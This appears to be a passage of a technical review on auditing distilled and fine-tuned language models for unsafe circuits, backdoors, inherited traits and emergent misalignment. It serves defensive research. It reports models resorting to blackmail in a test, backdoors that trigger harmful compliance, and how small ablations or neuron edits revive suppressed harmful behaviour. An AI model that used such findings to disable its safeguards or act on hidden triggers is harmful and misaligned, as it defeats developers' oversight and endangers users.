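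The teacher's MLP blocks in layers 9 and 10 both resembled the student's block in layer 4, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. The correct answer also becomes readable at about these layers in both models. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student merged the two blocks, though exchanging activations would be a stronger test. The teacher's block in layer 8, which pushes the model towards repeating the last number, had no close counterpart. Losing it probably helped the student, since ablating it in the teacher raised the logit difference by 0.146.

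### Copied layers

In each of the three pairs, both heads have the same number within their layers (4, 11 and 1). If the numbering were arbitrary, the chance of all three pairs matching would be about 1 in 1,700. They probably match because the student began with copies of some of the teacher's layers.

Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, report that the developers of DistilBERT initialised its six layers from BERT's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. If DistilGPT-2 was initialised the same way, its layers 2, 3 and 4 started as copies of GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9, which matches the locations of the paired heads. The head and the MLP block without counterparts are in GPT-2's layers 1 and 8, which this scheme leaves out. Neither paper makes this connection, so it is an inference.

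Results on the IOI task give it some further support. Haskins and Adams paired the previous-token heads 4.11 and 2.11, which fit the copying scheme, and found almost identical attention patterns. Their pairs for duplicate token heads, induction heads and name movers don't fit the scheme, and all matched less closely.

If the student's layers were copied from the teacher, this comparison resembles one between a parent model and its fine-tuned copy. It then provides little evidence about whether a student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs would develop matching heads. The same limitation applies to Minitron, whose developers removed half of Llama's 32 layers before training the rest to imitate the original.

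Copied weights can account for much of a student's ability. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues built a six-layer model from GPT-2's layers and trained it on ordinary text without a teacher. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a standard benchmark was 44.5, compared with 45.3 for DistilGPT-2, although DistilGPT-2 did better after both were fine-tuned. An auditor could use a model like this as a control. If its circuit matches the teacher's as well as the student's circuit does, the student's match is not evidence that distillation transferred the mechanism.

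### An alignment score

Comparing heads by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams proposed a score that combines how similar two components are with how much each matters to the task. Let $d(m)$ be model $m$'s average logit difference and $d(m \setminus c)$ its value after ablating component $c$. The component's influence is

$$I_m(c) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; d(m) - d(m \setminus c)\big)}{\max_{c'} \max\big(0,\; d(m) - d(m \setminus c')\big)}$$

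The most important component in each model has an influence of 1, and any component that doesn't help has an influence of 0.

The similarity $S$ of two heads is the cosine between their average activations. For MLP blocks, the researchers find the three directions in which each block's activations vary most, and average the absolute cosines between corresponding directions. Each teacher component $c$ then gets its nearest neighbour $\pi(c)$ among the student's components of the same type. With $n$ components in the teacher, the alignment score is

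$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} S\big(c, \pi(c)\big)\Big(1 - \big|I_T(c) - I_S(\pi(c))\big|\Big)$$

In an invented example, ablating three teacher heads one at a time lowers the logit difference by 2, 1 and 0, giving influences of 1, 0.5 and 0. Ablating two student heads the same way lowers it by 3 and 0.6, giving influences of 1 and 0.2.

| Teacher head | Influence | Nearest student head | Influence | Similarity | Contribution |
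|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | S1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 |
| T2 | 0.5 | S1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| T3 | 0 | S2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 |

The score is 2.06/3, or 0.69. The published scores are much higher:

| Models | Task | Alignment score | Logit difference, first model | Logit difference, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama / Minitron | Number sequences | 0.98 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
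| GPT-2 / DistilGPT-2 | Number sequences | 0.95 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 / DistilGPT-2 | Sequences of number words | 0.94 | 3.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-2 / DistilGPT-2 | IOI | 0.92 | 3.2 | −0.5 |
| BERT / DistilBERT | Number sequences | 0.89 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 / DistilBERT | Number sequences | 0.77 | 6.1 | −0.2 |

### Why 0.95 needs a control

GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, score 0.77 even though they have different architectures and DistilBERT on average prefers the wrong number. Haskins and Adams point out that this is substantially lower than the other scores, but it is still high for two models with so little in common.

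This happens because the formula gives every teacher component equal weight, including those that play no part in the task. When neither component in a pair affects the task, their influences match exactly, so the pair contributes its full similarity. Suppose the teacher in the example had seven more heads with no influence, each with a similarity of 0.95 to a student head that also has none. The score would rise from 0.69 to 0.87. If the student then had nothing resembling T1 or T2, the two heads that matter most, it would still score 0.74.

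Similarity is also a weak filter here. The second factor in the formula never exceeds 1, so a score of 0.77 means GPT-2's components average at least about 0.77 similarity to their nearest neighbours in DistilBERT. A model with strong noise added to its activations scored only about 0.2, but that is a poor baseline for an audit, because the realistic alternative to a faithful student is a working model that uses different mechanisms.

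Measured from the unrelated pair, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 are 77% of the way to a perfect score:

$$\frac{0.945 - 0.765}{1 - 0.765} = 0.77$$

Even this figure depends on a single control pair. A better control would have the student's architecture and size but no connection to the teacher. The auditor would also have to score it with the same settings, because the absolute scores vary with them. With 100 prompts instead of 384, the score for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 fell from 0.945 to 0.865. Other ways of pairing components and scaling influence gave scores between 0.81 and 0.95. The ranking of the three teacher–student pairs stayed the same throughout.

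DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92 on IOI even though it can't do the task. Haskins and Adams take such cases as evidence that the score measures something other than performance. That may be so, but influence means little in a model that prefers the wrong answer even before ablation. An auditor should confirm that both models can do the task, then average only over components that matter in at least one of them.

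### Training a student to copy the circuit

Ordinary distillation doesn't directly train the student to copy the teacher's mechanism. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) added training that does. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion. The two tasks were entity tracking, with seven boxes, and theory of mind, in which a model reads a short story and says what a character believes, even when the character hasn't seen an object move.

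For each student head in the circuit, they found the teacher head whose ablation had the most similar effect on accuracy. They then trained the student to give the teacher's answers while making each pair of heads respond to prompts in similar ways. To compare two heads, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). On a batch of $m$ prompts, $K_{ij}$ measures how similar the student head's activations are on prompts $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ does the same for the teacher head. Then

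$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\,\operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

where $H$ subtracts the averages. CKA is 1 if both heads group the prompts in the same way, whatever coordinates they use. The training loss adds $\lambda(1 - \text{CKA})$ for each pair, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter student, with the whole model and with only its circuit active.

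| Training | Entity tracking: model | Entity tracking: circuit | Theory of mind: model | Theory of mind: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Same, plus CKA on random pairs | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Same, plus CKA on whole layers | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
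| Same, plus CKA on matched pairs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Matched pairs gave the best results, and random pairs did worse than no training. But for theory of mind, the advantage of matched pairs over aligning whole layers was not statistically significant in this student.

Better accuracy doesn't prove that the student learned the teacher's mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues tested this separately in the smaller student on entity tracking. Average CKA between matched heads was 0.37 before training, 0.41 after training on the teacher's answers alone, and 0.71 after training with circuit alignment. The increase with circuit alignment is unsurprising because that training directly optimizes for higher CKA.

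Patching gives more independent evidence. The researchers measured how much each head contributes directly to the answer and compared the rankings of matched heads in the two models. The rank correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.27 when the student trained only on the teacher's answers, and to 0.55 with circuit alignment. Imitating answers therefore barely changed the correspondence, and even deliberate copying produced only a moderate match. This gives auditors a reason not to assume that an ordinary student shares its teacher's mechanism.

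The method requires access to the teacher's activations, a known circuit, and a student that can already do the task to some extent. It also pairs heads crudely, using only the size of each head's effect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect also occurred when the training data was code or written-out reasoning. It occurred mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

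Cloud and colleagues explained the role of the shared base with a theoretical argument about small steps of gradient descent. In simplified form, suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's then change by a small amount $\delta$. On a training input, let $J$ describe how the output responds to changes in the weights, so the teacher's output moves by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared gap between the outputs, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between the two changes is

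$$\delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J \delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training input is about. If the student starts from a different point than the teacher, it has a different $J$ and the gap in outputs is no longer $J\delta$, so this guarantee doesn't hold.

The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't show that the student will move far enough, or in the right way, to display the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that plain gradient descent fitted language models to the training data about as well as the Adam optimiser but didn't transfer the trait. They cite other researchers who transferred the trait with plain gradient descent by tuning its settings, but they couldn't reproduce that result. Training all the weights also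 failed to transfer the trait in the three models they tried, whereas LoRA succeeded. The theorem alone can't explain these differences.

### What carries the trait

Earlier explanations focused on the training tokens. One proposed that certain numbers are entangled with certain animals, so making the number more likely also makes the animal more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues found the effect survived when they removed the entangled tokens. They traced most of the signal to a small share of positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the general idea as teacher and student sharing meaningless connections.

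Blank and colleagues looked inside the models instead. They found that a trait travels mostly as a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its residual stream. If $h$ is the activation just before the model's reply, the two vectors are

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average}\big[h_{\text{base}}(\text{trait prompt}) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral prompt})\big]$$

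$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{average}\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral prompt})\big]$$

As training progressed, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's, whereas the cosine stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the transfer. Resetting the trained student's activity along its own vector to the base model's level removed more than half of the trait, so the rest must have another source.

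The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned preferences for those whose vectors most changed the base model's stated preference. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer. Vectors from one model were much less useful for predicting another model's number sequences, which fits the need for teacher and student to share a base model.

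Circuit matching could easily miss this kind of trait. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the input to later components, but it needn't create new connections or change which heads the circuit uses. An auditor who has the base model can calculate the student's vector and compare it with one for the suspected trait. A match would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove that the student has the trait, because students learned their teachers' vectors even when these were random and had no visible effect on behaviour.

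The auditor may not need the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from the student's LoRA weights, using word directions calculated from the base model. The auditor should also look for traits related to the teacher's, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often acquire them.

### When teacher and student have different bases

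A student can inherit its teacher's traits even when the two have different base models. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* describes fine-tuning the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on responses to 10,000 prompts. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the student inherited two of its traits: doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The student largely did not inherit these traits when non-Gemini models wrote the responses. The researchers consider subliminal learning an unlikely explanation because the two Gemini models have different initialisations.

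Dropping the prompts where a response mentioned a date, about 7% of the total, from the training data had almost no effect on the date confusion. Replacing the Gemini responses to those prompts with another model's removed it. Dropping role-play prompts and replacing their responses had the same effects on blackmail. The other Gemini responses were evidently enough to preserve each trait unless the student also saw examples of different behaviour.

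But traits don't always transfer. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained students from an American open model on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is heavily censored on topics sensitive to China. The students became better at finance and no more censored. The researchers' company sells such models. The training also covered a narrow subject, so this result may not extend to students trained on general conversation.

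Distillation can also reduce one harm while increasing another, so a clean result for one is weak evidence about the other. Hugging Face, which released DistilGPT-2, cites one study that found less toxicity in distilled versions of GPT-2 and another that found greater gender disparities in DistilGPT-2 than in its teacher.

None of these studies matched a circuit for an unsafe behaviour between a teacher and its student. *Distilled Circuits* and *Circuit Distillation* compared the mechanisms of harmless skills, while the work on inherited traits measured behaviour, directions or weights. Researchers could test whether circuit matching predicts which students misbehave by training several students from a teacher with a known unsafe circuit, varying the base model and the data. Without such a test, failing to find the teacher's circuit in a student is weak evidence of safety, especially as the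 student could have a dormant version of the circuit or produce the behaviour through a different mechanism.

### What to record about a student's origin

Knowing which model wrote the training data is not enough. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, a biased model can also pass on its trait by selecting from existing data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, did without a teacher altogether. They trained models on random numbers and changed their favourite animals by leaving chosen numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of one recipe with different seeds. The record should therefore cover the whole training process:

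| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact checkpoint each model started from, and any layers copied from the teacher | Shows whether numbering is a reasonable first pairing and whether subliminal learning is a particular concern |
| Every model that wrote, scored or filtered the data, with its system prompts | Identifies whose traits the student could have acquired |
| The prompts and responses, including those removed | Allows the developer to retrain with another model's responses instead of only dropping examples |
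| The loss, the optimiser and which weights were trained | Shows whether the student had a direct incentive to copy internal activations, and affects whether traits transfer |
| The student's weights before distillation | Separates what distillation changed from what was already there |

If the developer can't say whether the student began with the teacher's layers, comparing the weights may settle it. The weights of separately trained layers should be almost uncorrelated, whereas a copied layer will probably still resemble its source unless later training changed it drastically.

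## Checking whether an unsafe circuit survived fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can stop a harmful behaviour while leaving the circuit that produced it intact. An unusual prompt or a little more training can then reactivate the circuit. To check for this, an auditor extracts a reference circuit from the parent model, which still shows the behaviour, and looks for it in the fine-tuned model.

### Four possible findings

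- Active: the reference circuit still produces the behaviour, perhaps only on prompts that the developer never tried.
- Dormant: the circuit still works, but something bypasses or suppresses it in normal use.
- Replaced: the behaviour still occurs, but another route now produces it.
- Absent: the circuit no longer works, and nothing has taken its place.

The auditor starts with the parts of the fine-tuned model that have the same numbers as those in the reference circuit, checks that pairing, and runs five tests. They can't repeat the extraction on the fine-tuned model because it no longer shows the behaviour on the test prompts.

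| Test | Active | Dormant | Replaced | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Unsafe on some prompts | Safe on ordinary prompts, possibly unsafe under a jailbreak | Unsafe on some prompts | Safe, even under adversarial prompts |
| Structural match | Circuits extracted on the unsafe prompts overlap about as much as repeated extractions | Paired parts have similar weights but are barely active | Circuit extracted on the unsafe prompts overlaps little with the reference | Paired parts have changed or do something else |
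| Patching in the parent's activations | Adds little, because the circuit already runs | Brings the behaviour back | Has little effect through the old parts | Has little effect |
| Ablating the reference circuit | Stops the behaviour | Changes nothing in normal use, but prevents patching from reviving the behaviour | Changes little | Changes nothing |
| Relearning | Not needed | Faster than in a model that never had the circuit | Not needed | No faster than in such a model |

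In the patching test, the auditor copies activations from the parent into the early parts of the fine-tuned model's circuit and lets that model's own later parts compute the output. Patching the last parts would write the parent's answer almost directly into the output, even if the fine-tuned model could not have produced it. Suppose the logit of a harmful reply minus that of a refusal is 4 in the parent and −2 in the fine-tuned model. If the patch raises the difference to 2.5, it recovers 4.5 of the 6-point gap, or 0.75. As a control, the auditor also patches in activations from harmless prompts. If these make the model harmful too, the patch has probably just damaged its safeguards.

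A relearning test also needs a control. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites an attack in which ten fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model answer harmful questions. A model might learn that quickly because its safety training is shallow, rather than because it still has a particular circuit. The auditor therefore has to use the same examples to train a comparable model that never had the circuit, and count the steps each model needs. Such a model may not exist if the circuit formed during pretraining.

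An active circuit with an unknown trigger looks dormant until someone finds the trigger. The patching test would revive the behaviour whether the circuit is dormant or active, so it can show that the circuit works but can't rule out that normal use activates it.

### Why dormant circuits are likely

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, showed how training can bypass a mechanism without dismantling it, using toxic language in GPT-2 medium. They wrote the output of an MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

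$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the input $x$, $\sigma$ is the non-linear function, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments, then searched for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors had a causal effect on toxicity.

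The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. All of them, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Small changes spread over many layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate the toxic neurons.

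To reverse the effect, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. If training had lowered $x \cdot k_i$ from 2 to 0.2, for example, multiplying by ten would restore it to 2. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to the 0.453 measured before DPO, so the toxic vectors clearly still worked. The model also predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the change. The two toxicity scores are this close partly because of the choice of ten, and a larger multiplier might have raised toxicity further.

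The equation suggests why training might leave such vectors alone. The gradient of the loss with respect to $v_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{MLP}(x)}$$

When a neuron barely responds to the training prompts, the first factor is close to zero, so training hardly changes the neuron's value vector. Lee and colleagues also suspect that the penalty for departing from the original model, which is common in preference training, encourages small changes spread over many layers.

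In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with three methods: supervised training on safe responses, DPO, and unlearning, which makes unwanted responses less likely. They used an artificial language in which a request's safety depends on how its task and object combine, just as designing a bicycle is harmless but designing a bomb is not. They also ran similar experiments on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

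All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights that mainly affected unsafe inputs. The changes pushed these inputs towards the null space of the weights $W$ (the vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$), so the layer passed on less of their content. Jailbreak prompts avoided this because their activations resembled those of safe prompts. An auditor who tests only plainly worded harmful requests could therefore conclude that a circuit is gone when it is only inactive on those requests.

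### Suppression in more recent work

Unlearning often has the same weakness in image classifiers. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods and could restore much of the supposedly forgotten information after most of them. The models had changed the boundaries between classes but kept the underlying features in their intermediate layers.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the problem in a small network that reports which attributes an input has. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting one attribute, then restored that output by changing a single number, its bias. They counted the output as restored only if it distinguished inputs with the attribute from inputs without it. Auditors should apply the same test to language models, because a change that raises an output on every input doesn't show that a detector survived.

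*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating a safeguard made up of about 3% of the attention heads and 0.8% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept most of its general ability. If safety training had dismantled the ability to comply, removing so small a part of the model should not have restored it.

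Changing the weights directly may not remove a mechanism either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Before any such fine-tuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses paired with either a reckless or a cautious description of the speaker. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions.

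Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But three attempts to remove the disposition afterwards by editing weights failed. In the clearest case, the edited model became misaligned at the same strength of added vector as the unedited one, and about 97% of the activation pattern re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared. An auditor who checked only that the edit had changed the intended weights would have missed this failure.

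Nadaf's results come from a single model, and the intervention that prevented broad misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Still, together with the earlier studies, they make it a realistic possibility that any behaviour suppressed by training or editing is only dormant. These experiments revive behaviours mainly by changing activations or weights directly, so they provide less evidence about how quickly retraining would revive them.

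### Models with a known backdoor

Nobody knows for certain whether a circuit is gone from an ordinary model, so researchers test their methods on models with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a trigger. Because they know the trigger and the behaviour, they can measure how well a method finds or removes the backdoor.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, did this with a modified form of LoRA. Standard LoRA adds $BAx$ to a layer's output, where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices. The intermediate values $Ax$, called latents, have no fixed meaning, for the same reason that the weights inside an attention head are arbitrary. TopKLoRA removes most of this freedom by keeping only the $k$ largest positive latents:

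$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\, \text{TopK}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(Ax)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the number of latents and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. Each latent detects one condition in the input and adds one direction to the output, so an analyst can treat it as a node in a circuit.

The search ranks latents by how much they account for the difference between prompts with and without the trigger. It then tries larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking until one meets two criteria. Ablating the set must stop the backdoor on every verification prompt, and keeping only that set in the adapter must produce the backdoor at a rate within two standard errors of the original. Masiak and colleagues applied the method to three base models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Ablating the verified circuit removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out prompts in every fine-tuned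 model.

The comparison with standard LoRA shows why that figure needs a control. These are the medians for Gemma-2-2B with adapters in nine layers:

| | Standard LoRA | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the adapter in the circuit | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| Backdoor rate after ablating a random set of the same size | 0% | 100% |
| Instruction-following kept after ablating the circuit | 28% | 98% |

The standard LoRA circuit was so large that deleting random latents worked just as well as deleting the circuit, and removing it also removed most of the useful training. The TopKLoRA circuit was specific to the backdoor. When the adapter covered only one layer, the results were less clean, and ablating the circuit in the two smaller models usually destroyed most of the instruction-following.

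Ablating at most 1.2–6.8% of the TopKLoRA latents, depending on the base model and the layers adapted, was enough to stop the backdoor. This was fewer latents than the full circuit contained, so a developer could eliminate a behaviour while leaving most of its circuit dormant in the model.

Masiak and colleagues also built 11 models in which they confined the backdoor to a known set of latents. With the largest set, a median of 98% of the circuit's latents were inside it, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With smaller sets, the median was between 39% and 80%, still far above chance. Keeping only the known set reproduced the backdoor in just two of the 11 models, but all 11 had smaller circuits inside the set that did reproduce it. Some latents evidently suppressed the backdoor when the rest of the adapter was missing. More than one circuit could produce the backdoor, so an auditor who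 used one of them as a reference might not recognise another.

The method works only if the developer used this kind of adapter and the auditor already knows the trigger. SafeSeek also needs the trigger, but can analyse models trained in the ordinary way. It uses gradient descent to learn which neurons to remove so that the model keeps its normal behaviour but ignores the trigger. Yu and colleagues tested three backdoors, which made the model refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, or mislabel text. The table gives the backdoor's success rate before and after ablation, on the dataset used to find the circuit and on a different one.

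| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Llama, mislabelling | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
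| Qwen, mislabelling | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

The first row is the paper's headline result, but in every other row the backdoor worked at least 5% of the time on new data. The method did worst on mislabelling in Llama, where the trigger was a writing style instead of a fixed string. Accuracy on other tasks mostly changed by no more than a few points. Checking this accuracy is essential because one variant of the method also reduced the backdoor rate to zero, but the model could no longer solve any of the maths problems, which showed that the variant had broken the model instead of isolating the backdoor.

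Features offer another way to look for a backdoor. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a 360-million-parameter model with its backdoored copy by subtracting one model's activations from the other's on the same text, then learning features of the difference. The best feature flagged only 25% of the samples that contained the trigger, but it flagged no samples without it.

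Kumar explains that the 25% follows from the scoring rule. Each feature flags the 5% of samples on which it is most active, which is 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could have flagged more than 25% of them. That maximum was reached because all 125 flagged samples contained the trigger. The best features from crosscoders, which learn from both models' activations jointly, almost never reached it. A newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

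Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to inspect the features without those labels, so the perfect precision does not carry over to a search for an unknown backdoor.

### Reusing a reference circuit

Extracting a new reference for every parent model would take a lot of work, but an auditor could avoid much of it if models with the same fault shared an internal mechanism. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models with emergent misalignment converge on similar directions even when their training data differs. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) summarise this result in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, saying that the cosine similarity between these directions was mostly above 0.8.

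Li and colleagues found that how similar the directions from two fine-tuned models are depends on the format of the training data. In OLMo, directions from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The average was −0.04 between directions from models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code. In Qwen, the cosine similarity was only 0.46 between the direction from a model trained on the medical advice and the direction from one trained on the same advice rewritten as code.

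Removing a misalignment direction taken from a different model can increase misalignment. In the OLMo model trained on medical advice, removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%.

Nadaf reports a cosine of 0.90 between directions from separately trained misaligned models, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. These models were trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, so the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that directions agree across advice-style data. Li and colleagues' results on code are harder to reconcile with Nadaf's other finding, that code shares much of its reckless-versus-cautious structure with the advice topics before any harmful fine-tuning. The two studies extracted directions in different ways, and a structure that several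 topics share in the original model does not necessarily lead every fine-tuned copy to the same direction.

A shared direction could also come from different parts in each model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they patched the outputs of 368 heads, one head at a time, into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Heads 18.3, 21.1 and 21.4 ranked in the top five for all three copies.

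They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model and compared the results with those from doing the same to random heads in the same layers.

| Harmful advice | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

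The selected heads mattered in all three models, but more than half of the misalignment remained in the medical model, so the five heads are an incomplete reference for that model. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. The swapped-in outputs recovered 59–119% of those heads' normal effect on the preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the heads are partly interchangeable, although it comes from only nine test prompts and one base model.

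These results support reusing a reference for models with the same base and similar training data, at least as a first check. If a reference from a model trained on advice fails to match a model trained on code, the code-trained model may have become misaligned in a different way.

An auditor may sometimes need to look for a damaged safeguard instead of a new unsafe circuit. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that shared directions make models behave safely across many topics, and that narrow fine-tuning can suppress or reverse these directions. If so, the auditor also needs a reference for the safety mechanism and should check whether that mechanism still works.

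### What the search can miss

A reference circuit covers one behaviour that someone has already found and analysed, so the audit might miss other unsafe circuits in the fine-tuned model. A trait inherited from a teacher may not need new connections. Comparing the whole model with its parent can reveal changes that no reference covers, and tensor similarity can do this without prompts, though only in special architectures. But these comparisons only detect differences, so they can't find an unsafe circuit that the model kept unchanged from its parent.

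Ablation can miss a circuit that has backups, as the name movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit do. Ablating every route together solves this only if the auditor has found them all. To find the others, the auditor can remove the known circuit and search again, repeating until patching no longer restores the behaviour. The auditor also needs to check the model's general ability in each round, since enough ablation will stop any behaviour by breaking the model.

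Backdoors may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally. A backdoor usually has a clear trigger and a narrow response, so an auditor can compare nearly identical prompts with and without the trigger. Deception or bad advice can take many forms and may have no single trigger. Ablation almost eliminated some backdoors but left between 11% and 23% of answers misaligned in Haseeb and Tahir's models, which is consistent with this difference. The studies used different methods and models, though, so the gap may have other causes. Emergent misalignment also results from deliberate training on harmful data, so it is only a partial stand-in for a fault that a developer introduces by accident.

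Failing to match the reference circuit is weak evidence that the model is safe. The evidence is stronger if patching also fails, relearning is no faster than in the control, and the same procedure has found dormant circuits in test models known to contain them.

### How a result should change the auditor's confidence

How much a result should change an auditor's mind depends on two error rates. The detection rate $d$ is how often the audit finds a surviving circuit when there is one, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is how often it reports one that isn't there. If the auditor's probability beforehand is $p$, Bayes' rule gives

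$$P(\text{survived} \mid \text{found}) = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

$$P(\text{survived} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{(1-d)p}{(1-d)p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

Egler and colleagues measured these rates for a related task. They gave an AI agent a fine-tuning dataset and the models before and after training, and asked it to judge whether the fine-tuning was malicious. The agent detected 56.2% of malicious cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. No study discussed here measures these rates for circuit matching in a realistic audit, so the table shows what Egler and colleagues' rates would mean for an audit of a surviving circuit.

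| Probability before the audit | If the audit finds a circuit | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 86% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 98% | 31% |

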